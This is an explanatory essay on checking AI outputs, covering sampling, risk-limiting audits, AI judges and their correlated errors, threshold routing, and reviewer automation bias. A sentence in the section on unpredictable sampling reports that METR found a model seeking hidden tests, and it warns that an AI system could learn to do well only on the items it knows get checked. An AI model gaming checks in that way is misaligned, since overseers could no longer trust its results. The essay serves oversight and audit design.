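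Longer documents can pass a spot check more often without being more reliable. Bańka and Chudziak built artificial documents from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. When they kept two false claims and five checks but increased the length from 10 claims to 80, the share of unreliable documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%, and the chance that a passing document was reliable fell from 82% to 53%. When false claims stayed at 20% of the total as length increased, that chance fell much less, from 82% to 76%. Adding seventy harmless facts to a document with two doubtful figures therefore makes a spot check much weaker, even if the writer doesn't intend it.

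The experiment is weak evidence about real AI reports. Bańka and Chudziak chose the number of false claims, drew the samples at random and used the existing labels as a perfect checker, so the results were almost bound to match the formula. They did not test documents written by AI systems or checks made by people. They also note that real claims differ in importance and that real errors may be related. An imperfect checker makes partial checks a little weaker. If the credit officer catches only 80% of the false claims she looks at, a clean check of five claims raises a 50% prior to 55% instead of 57%.

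### Sampling by consequence

The credit officer can do better than a random sample, because she knows which claims matter to the loan. If 8 of the 40 claims affect repayment, she can check all 8. A random sample of 8 claims would include fewer than two of them on average.

A similar approach works for batches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders would each cost €50,000 if the AI system entered them wrongly, and the other 980 would each cost €500. If 1% of entries are wrong in both groups, the expected loss is €10,000 from the large orders and €4,900 from the small ones. The clerk can check all 20 large orders and a random sample of 80 small ones. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, because the sampler divides the items into groups (strata) and decides how many to check in each. Each large order is worth checking because its break-even error rate is so low. A user can also choose which items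 to check by an automated confidence score, if the score is reliable.

The clerk then has to weight the results by each group's share of the batch. If she finds two errors among the 20 large orders and none among the 80 small ones, 2% of the entries she checked are wrong. But the 10% error rate among large orders applies to only 2% of the batch, so her estimate for the whole batch is 0.2%.

Results for a whole batch can also hide a high error rate in one part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If only 15 of the clerk's 299 clean entries came from handwritten orders, the upper limit for handwritten orders is 18%, compared with 1% for the whole batch.

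Election auditors sometimes give more weight to groups of ballots that could contain a large error. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) recommends weights based on the largest possible error in each group, which is the number of ballots plus the reported winner's lead there. If a precinct with 500 ballots reports 300 votes for the winner and 150 for the runner-up, the largest possible error in the lead is 650 votes, since all 500 people might have voted for the runner-up. If the runner-up leads by 90 in another precinct with 500 ballots, the largest error that could have helped the winner is 410 votes.

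### Keeping the sample unpredictable and current

A sample represents the rest of the batch only if the producer could not treat the sampled items differently. If a clerk always checks the first ten entries of the day, a supplier who notices can make sure those ten are right. An AI system trained on the clerk's corrections could learn the same pattern. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden tests, so this concern is not only theoretical.

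Public officials have good procedures for choosing ballots unpredictably. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) recommend starting with a physical source of randomness, such as dice, to which several people contribute. This produces a number called a seed, which goes into a published formula that generates the list of ballots to inspect. Nobody can predict the list before the dice are rolled. Once the seed is known, the the list can be recalculated by anyone using the formula. *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026) reports that ten employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream in November 2026 to produce a 20-digit seed.

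The producer must also be unable to change the work after learning which items are in the sample. When Georgia audited its June 2026 primary runoff, an official posted a hash of the file of machine counts (The Citizen, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code, so anyone could confirm that the published counts were the ones the audit started with. The brake company could similarly save a copy of the day's entries where the AI system cannot alter it, and only then draw the sample.

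A sample only measures the process that produced it. If the provider replaces the model behind the order system, or the company starts sending it orders in another language, the company needs a new sample before it can claim an error rate below 1%, because the 299 clean entries came from the old process. Providers do not always announce changes, so the company could also check 25 random entries every week. If a change raised the error rate to 5%, the clerk would have a 72% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 92% chance within two. A small rise would take longer to detect.

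### Risk-limiting audits

The number of items to inspect depends on the question the check must answer. Election officials who count votes by machine, for example, need to know whether the reported winner won, and they can often establish this without measuring the machines' accuracy precisely. In a risk-limiting audit, they inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count if the reported winner lost.

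One method Lindeman and Stark explain uses Wald's test. If the machines report that a candidate won 60% of the vote, the auditors test a slightly lower share, 59%, against a tie. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else, and stop when the score exceeds 9.9. Fourteen ballots for the winner would be enough if they were the first fourteen drawn. If the score falls below 0.011, the auditors count all the ballots. These rules give a risk limit of 10%.

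Their other method compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. If all the records match, the auditors can stop after 4.8/*m* ballots, where *m* is the winner's margin as a share of all ballots. The formula for clean samples gives a similar number. At 90% confidence, *n* clean items rule out error rates above about 2.3/*n*. Switching one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so errors could reverse the result only if they affected at least *m*/2 of the ballots. Setting 2.3/*n* equal to *m*/2 gives *n* = 4.6/*m*.

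| Winner's share, two candidates | Margin | Ballots read without machine records, on average | Ballots compared with machine records, if all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

A discrepancy in the winner's favour increases the number of ballots to compare. At a 10% margin, each ballot on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 14, and each on which it overstated the lead by two votes adds 70.

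At the other extreme, Georgia's 2020 presidential audit required a hand count of just over 5 million ballots because the margin was only 0.3%, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, after a Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). At that margin, about 40 matching ballots would be enough for the comparison method at a 10% risk limit.

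Sampling in large groups can waste most of the effort. In 2022, Georgia audited whole batches of ballots and counted more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) estimates that a method based on individual cards would have needed about 1,300. Checking many claims from the same AI report can be similarly inefficient if errors tend to occur together, for example because the system misread one source. Checking one claim from each of 300 reports then reveals more about the system than checking 300 claims from eight reports.

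Some election laws instead require a fixed percentage. Wyoming's counties hand-counted 5% of ballots in certain races in 2026. A fixed percentage is easy to plan, but it can be far more than a landslide requires and too little for a close race. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that auditors control the risk by calculating how strong the evidence is and continuing when it is weak, not by the size of the first sample. *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) proposes a simple stopping rule that does not use the reported margin. The auditors stop when the winner's lead in the sample is at least β times the square root of the number of votes sampled for the two candidates, where β depends on the number of ballots cast and the risk limit. If β were 3, a lead of 65 votes to 35 would be enough.

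Every such audit depends on the paper records and the people who read them. The Carter Center's *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) reports that Fulton County divided large batches into piles without recording which team handled each pile, which made it harder to show that the ballots were complete and unaltered. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that auditors in Campbell County, Wyoming, found ten discrepancies and concluded that their own counters had made all ten. A company that compares AI outputs with human answers should likewise investigate each disagreement before counting it as an AI error.

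The brake company could use the same method on a survey. Suppose it asks an AI system to sort 10,000 customer comments by which of two brake levers each customer prefers, and the system reports that 60% prefer the new one. The manager only wants to know which lever is more popular, and the system would have had to misclassify at least 10% of the comments to reverse that result. If she reads 24 randomly chosen comments and agrees with the system about all of them, she can be 90% confident that it misclassified no more than about 9%. If the system had reported 52%, she would need to read 120 comments, because misclassifying only 2% could change the answer.

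## Automated checks and when to pass an output on for a stronger one

A program can check every output rather than just a sample, but it will miss some errors and raise some false alarms. It is often most useful for sorting outputs, so that people spend their time on the doubtful ones. This combines a weak check, which takes little effort but is fallible, with a strong check, whose result the user treats as decisive. For example, when the brake company's AI system enters an order, a second AI model can compare the entry with the original in a few seconds, and a clerk can look at the entries it flags.

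### Stated confidence, repeated answers and self-review

The simplest automated check is to ask the AI system how confident it is. Its answer is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that claims with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 90% of the time. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true answer with 99% confidence, but only 65% of the ranges did. Most of the studies it cites date from 2024 or earlier, so a company should test the system it uses. If a clerk has checked 200 entries with a stated confidence of 99% and found 8 of them wrong, the company should treat "99%" as 96%.

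Another check is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that learned a mistake in training will tend to repeat it. If the order system reads the delivery date 3/4 on a British order as 4 March, it will probably do so on every attempt.

In self-review, an AI system rereads its own answer and tries to correct it. Liu and colleagues cite findings that models' reasoning often gets worse when they do this without outside help, and that apparent improvements depended on external feedback. A company that wants self-review to work should therefore give the system new information, such as the result of a software test.

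Liu and colleagues object that all these methods measure the state of the model and cannot establish whether its answer is true. That is a good reason not to treat the methods as decisive, but a weak check can be worth making if it scores right answers higher, on average, than wrong ones.

### How accurate AI judges are

A user can also ask a second model to judge the first one's output. AI judges do very well when they are given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 difficult questions, the correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. On average, the judges classified 96.5% of Gemini's answers correctly. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answers agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of factual questions. These results are useful to developers who score models on tests, but a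 user who already has the correct answer rarely needs to ask an AI system for one.

The 96.5% figure is also partly circular. Vaugrante and Hagendorff made 60 versions of the judges by varying the instructions and settings, and took the majority's verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the versions agreed, which happened on 553 of the 600 questions. A mistake that nearly all the versions made would therefore count as correct.

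Judges do worse without a reference answer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on checking AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The models averaged between 77% and 88% in balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. Harder problems can lower such scores sharply. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a specialised model scored 37.3 on a new test of finding errors in mathematics, compared with 78.3 on an older one.

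Naik and colleagues found two common reasons why judges accept flawed proofs. Some judges repeat the flawed reasoning and approve it, and others invent an argument to fill a gap without reporting the gap. One of their remedies uses the second habit by having the judge repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

A judge can instead solve the problem itself and compare answers. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this works best when the judge is good at the subject. A judge that is confident in its own wrong answer will penalise correct ones.

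A judge's instructions also affect its mistakes. In Naik and colleagues' tests, a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, more detailed instructions hardly changed accuracy but did change which errors the judges made. False acceptances fell from 81.3% of all errors to 52.4%, which at 96.5% accuracy is a drop from about 28 per 1,000 answers to about 18. A user who loses more from a false acceptance than from a false rejection is better off with the stricter judge, even if both have the same accuracy.

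Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict also depends on the task:

- In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a university policy assistant's answers for correctness and gave an average of 1.44 out of 2, while human raters gave 1.24. The two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers was stricter than the human raters, partly because it rejected answers that were correct but less specific than the official one.
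- In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), an AI judge gave credit for unfinished mathematics. A strict program that compared formulas made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers that it could not read.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an AI model's grading of a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grading.

An AI judge's record on one task is therefore a poor guide to its record on another, and users should compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample of their own work. Few researchers do this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge had validated it against human judgement.

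### When different models make the same mistake

Asking several models for a verdict helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

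Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. If two judges were each wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 6 cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 48, so the second judge would miss 60% of the first one's errors.

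Statisticians summarise this loss with an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For these three models the result is about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number measures how much independent information the judges provide and does not predict the accuracy of their majority vote. That vote was right in 93.3% of cases, slightly above the judges' average of 92%. On a second set of 300 cases about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the average of 71%.

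Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges and was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, they would almost never have been wrong.

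In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one. Models' errors also overlap in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

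Mistakes in the reference answers could explain some of this correlation, because models that all answer correctly will appear to make the same error when the reference answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 10% of the reference answers for a panel of ten weaker judges (five models, each with two sets of instructions), and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. The test is less reassuring about the three strongest models, because they disagreed with the reference answers in only 8% of cases. A few wrong reference answers could therefore account for a much larger share of their apparent errors.

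Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, but can also make it less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones and raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Adding another kind of evidence, such as the original order or a stock record, is usually better. Several models can still help sort outputs, because a disagreement between them is a good reason to send an output to a person.

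### Correcting a judge's count

The share of outputs that a judge flags is not the share that are wrong, because the judge misses some errors and flags some good outputs. A user who knows how often it does each can correct the count. With *p*, *d* and *f* defined as before (the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of wrong outputs the check catches and the share of good outputs it flags), the flagged share *q* is

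*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the order entries. It catches 80% of wrong entries (a sensitivity of 0.8) and passes 95% of good ones (a specificity of 0.95), flagging the other 5% by mistake. The estimated share of wrong entries is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

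The correction does not show which entries are wrong, and about 45 of every 120 that the judge flags are good.

In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge marked 37.9% of a model's answers as incorrect, while human raters marked only 28.0%. The judge flagged 96.8% of the answers that the humans considered wrong and 15% of those they considered right. If it flagged 30% of another batch of similar answers, correcting for these error rates would lower the estimate to about 18%.

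The estimate depends on accurate figures for *d* and *f*. If the company tested its judge on 50 wrong entries and the judge caught 40, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, which would put the error rate between 8.3% and 11.3%. When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters even more. If the judge flags 7% of good entries instead of 5%, the estimate falls from 9.3% to 6.8%. If the share of all outputs flagged is lower than *f*, the estimate is negative, which suggests that *f* has changed or that the batch is too small.

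A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is judging. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, which often shared their mistakes, and underestimated that of stronger ones, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the error figures for each pair of model and judge. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them without modelling the judge's errors.

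### The two-threshold rule

The user must decide whether to accept each output, reject it or pay for a strong check. Suppose a clerk can determine for €10 whether an order entry is right. Accepting a wrong entry costs €500, and rejecting a right one costs €100 because a salesperson has to take the order again. The company has to correct a wrong entry in any case, so the cost of correcting it does not affect the choice.

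If the probability that the entry is right is *w*, the expected costs are:

- €500 × (1 − *w*) to accept it
- €100 × *w* to reject it
- €10 to check it

Checking is cheaper than accepting when 10 < 500(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* is below 98%. It is cheaper than rejecting when 10 < 100*w*, that is, when *w* is above 10%. The company should therefore accept entries with *w* above 98%, reject those with *w* below 10% and check the rest.

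| Probability that the entry is right | Accept | Reject | Check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | €2.50 | €99.50 | €10 | Accept |
| 95% | €25 | €95 | €10 | Check |
| 50% | €250 | €50 | €10 | Check |
| 5% | €475 | €5 | €10 | Reject |

In general, if a strong check costs *c*, a false acceptance costs *L* and a false rejection costs *h*, the user should accept an output if its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*/*L*, reject it if that probability is below *c*/*h*, and use the strong check in between. The upper threshold is the break-even error rate applied to a single output, since an entry that is 98% likely to be right has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the strong check costs more than *Lh*/(*L* + *h*), about €83 here, it is never worth making, and the company should accept entries that are more than 83% likely to be right and reject the rest.

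Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the medical form of this rule in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can treat the patient, withhold treatment or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer calculated a probability of disease below which the doctor should neither treat nor test, and a higher probability above which the doctor should treat without testing. They allowed for tests that could be wrong and could harm the patient, both of which narrow the range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile.

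### Calibration and sharpness

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) derives the two-threshold rule for AI systems whose weak check gives each output a score between 0 and 1, and proves that the rule is optimal if the scores are calibrated. If they are not, the thresholds are in the wrong places. Suppose entries with a score of 0.99 are right only 95% of the time. The company would accept them, expecting to lose an average of €5 per entry, but would actually lose €25, when it could have checked them for €10 each.

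To be useful, a weak check must be sharp as well as calibrated. A sharp check gives scores that are often close to 0 or 1. If 90% of entries are right, a program that scores every entry 90% is perfectly calibrated, but the company would have to send them all to the clerk at €10 each.

Suppose a sharper program scores nine entries in ten at 99% and the rest at 9%. It can also be perfectly calibrated, since its average score is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%. The company would accept the first group at an expected cost of €5 per entry and reject the second at €9 per entry. Its average cost would be €5.40 per entry, without any strong checks.

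### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Real scores are rarely well calibrated, and the mix of outputs can change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that learns its two thresholds from the strong checks it makes. The user sets two targets, α for the share of wrong outputs the algorithm accepts and β for the share of right outputs it rejects. Outputs that score between the thresholds always go to the strong check.

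The algorithm changes the accept threshold only when a strong check finds a wrong output. If that output scored above the threshold, the algorithm raises the threshold by the step size multiplied by 1 − α. If it scored below, the algorithm lowers the threshold by the step size multiplied by α. With a target α of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.0095 or falls by 0.0005. These changes balance when one wrong output in 20 scores above the threshold, because one rise of 0.0095 cancels 19 falls of 0.0005. The reject threshold works the other way round, moving only when a strong check finds a right output and falling if that output scored below it.

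The algorithm must also send the strong check a random selection of the high-scoring outputs it would otherwise accept. Without these checks, it could not detect when it was accepting wrong outputs. If the threshold fell too low, almost everything would score above it, and the algorithm would have no evidence for raising it again. For the same reason, it randomly checks some outputs it would otherwise reject. If it checks only one in ten outputs that score above the threshold, it makes the resulting adjustment ten times as large, because each error it finds represents about ten.

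Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as a model proposed it.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the algorithm achieved about 90% of the improvement that strong checks could provide, using 54% as many of them. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less sharp. It solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem.

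### What the error guarantee leaves out

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error rates will probably stay below the targets plus a margin, whatever outputs it receives. The margin shrinks slowly as evidence accumulates. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on one in ten high-scoring outputs and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates settled close to their targets, which is much better than the proof guarantees.

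The guarantee limits the share of wrong outputs that the algorithm accepts. A user may care more about the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often outputs are wrong overall. Suppose the algorithm accepts 5% of wrong outputs and two-thirds of right ones without a strong check. If half of all outputs are wrong, about 7% of those it accepts this way will be wrong. If 90% are wrong, the share rises to about 40%.

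| Wrong outputs in a batch of 1,000 | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 600 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 25 | 333 | 7% |
| 900 | 45 | 67 | 40% |

The algorithm meets a 5% target in every row. A company that needs an error rate below 1% among accepted entries would get that only with the first batch, so it should also measure this rate, which it can do using the random strong checks.

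The guarantee is also an average over all outputs. If most errors were in typed orders, the algorithm could accept 2% of those errors and 30% of the errors in handwritten orders and still meet its target. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of order would help, but each would need enough strong checks of its own.

Kiyani and colleagues treat the strong check's verdict as the truth. If a clerk approves wrong entries, the algorithm will learn to accept more of them, so human reviewers' mistakes limit what it can achieve.

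A more expensive AI model used as the stronger check can make the same errors as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing an explanation, with three ordinary language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The comparison used about 5,000 judgements that people had also made. When one of the cheap models was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict more than 85% of the time, whereas independent errors would have led to agreement only about half the time.

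Passing doubtful cases from a cheap model to a language model therefore saved money but did little to improve accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than with the best single judge. Using more expensive language models did not fix this. A strong check can correct a weak one only if it correctly judges cases the weak one gets wrong, so a company should test it on the weak check's confident mistakes before paying for it.

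### How much review remains

In *The Checking Problem*, the independent researcher Prerit Ahuja measured how much work these methods leave for human reviewers in financial firms. He gave four AI models six kinds of document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling accounts. Each model worked in three ways:

- It simply did the task.
- It also cited a source and stated its confidence for each item, and declined to answer where the document gave no support.
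- It did all of this and then reviewed its own work.

This made 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each one three times and judged it by two standards. The demonstration standard required a configuration to get everything right in one run on one case, and 57 met it. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy, the same output on repeated runs, genuine citations and confidence scores that distinguished right items from wrong ones. Only 32 configurations met it. Of the 25 that met only the demonstration standard, inaccuracy contributed to 22 failures, and the other three failed only because their outputs changed between runs.

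Ahuja then calculated what share of items a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. He chose a confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a company would have to apply a threshold chosen on past cases to new work.

| Method | Items a person must review | Average time per run | Met the 1% error target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 100% | 9.7 seconds | 20 of 20 |
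| Citations and confidence | 49% | 11.9 seconds | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-review | 44% | 22.1 seconds | 16 of 20 |

If a system states no confidence, reviewers can't tell which outputs to skip, so someone must review everything. Using stated confidence roughly halved the work but sometimes missed the error target. The paper's table shows that both methods with less review missed the target, in three and four of 20 configurations, although the abstract describes self-review as the only method that did. A difference of one configuration is too small to show that self-review made the results less safe.

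Self-review took 2.3 times as long as the plain method, and Ahuja found no sign that it improved accuracy. It could still be worth using if it really cut the share of items a person must review from 49% to 44%, because ten more seconds of computing would cost much less than that person's time. The sample is too small to establish that reduction.

Stated confidence was also much less useful for some tasks than for others. When the models summarised real company filings, a correct item had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. A reviewer who used confidence to choose what to check would have done little better than choosing at random.

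The study has one author and covers only six kinds of work. Four of the six used artificial documents, which are tidier than real ones, so the models would probably do worse in practice. One of Ahuja's answer keys was also wrong. It classified a client as meeting size thresholds that the client did not meet, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake. All his automated checks had passed. He discovered the error only because the results for that case looked implausible and he went back to the document.

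## Human review: what reviewers catch and how much they can handle

Like an automated check, a human reviewer has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but her hours are also limited. All three can vary. A reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, when she has already seen the AI system's answer, or when she has a long queue.

### Measuring a reviewer

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors. Suppose a supervisor at the brake company secretly changes 100 correct order entries over several weeks, and the clerk catches 70 of them. Her detection rate is about 70%, and plausibly between 60% and 78%. The supervisor restores the altered entries before production starts. To count the clerk's false alarms, the supervisor also has someone recheck the entries she queried.

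The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she caught 21 of the AI system's own errors in the same weeks, there were probably about 30 (21 / 0.7), and she missed about 9. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. If she caught only half of the real ones, there were 42, and she missed 21.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe two ways to make realistic planted errors. A supervisor can alter a correct output, which is easy but may produce mistakes that the AI system would never make. She can also reuse AI errors that people have corrected, though there may be few of them.

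Airports have long used a system called Threat Image Projection to test baggage screeners. It inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags, and screeners learn that a threat was fictitious right after they detect it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for proper review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' available time. If 450 entries a week need six minutes each, the load is 45 hours. A clerk with 30 hours can review two-thirds of the entries properly or give every entry four minutes. If she reviews two-thirds and catches 70% of the errors in them, she catches about 47% of all errors.

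### Rare errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this for visual screening tasks such as looking for knives in luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers in the 2005 study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

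The drop was even larger among players of an airport screening game. They spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Planting too many errors can make a reviewer's detection rate look higher than it is in ordinary work. If a supervisor tests the clerk on a batch in which half the entries are wrong, the clerk might catch 93% of the errors, compared with nearer 70% in ordinary work. Planted errors should be rare enough to keep the overall error rate close to normal, which makes the test take longer.

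The effect has proved hard to remove. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. Neither showing them half of the display at a time nor using an eye tracker to tell them which parts they had not yet looked at reduced it. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

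Planted targets seem to help in the same way. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the one being sought. A supervisor who plants only wrong dates may therefore do little to help the clerk notice wrong part numbers.

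There is also evidence against planting test cases as a remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that doing so in breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. All of this research concerns images. The size of the effect may well differ for text such as orders or legal briefs, so a company has to measure it on its own work.

### When the AI system has already answered

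Reviewers of AI work usually see a proposed answer before forming their own. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects experts. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
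|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI system's suggestion was wrong. A hospital most needs a reviewer for these cases, so a radiologist who is 80% accurate on ordinary cases might add very little as a check on the system.

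Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that whether people check an AI's answer is partly a choice. In five experiments, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI, most of them on solving mazes. Participants copied its mistakes less often when its explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out alone, and when a correct answer earned them more money. This roughly fits the break-even rule. It also means that an explanation helps little if reading it takes as long as doing the task.

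People do not always rely too much on AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true, showing them an AI system's probability and a link to a web search. Participants made less effort when the AI system was confident, consistent with the other experiments. But they also gave its confident predictions too little weight, and would have been right more often if they had followed them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves.

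The two results are compatible because a reviewer can follow a wrong suggestion in one case and overrule a right one in the next. A company that wants to catch errors has to measure both mistakes. Counting only how often reviewers disagree with the AI system would not show how often they make either one.

### Paying for attention

Reviewers can become less attentive when the AI is better. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

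Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations management, analysed the economics of this problem and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. If an AI system is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything will have an excellent record. As the system becomes more reliable, an employer who pays for accurate results must therefore pay more to make careful reading worth the reviewer's effort.

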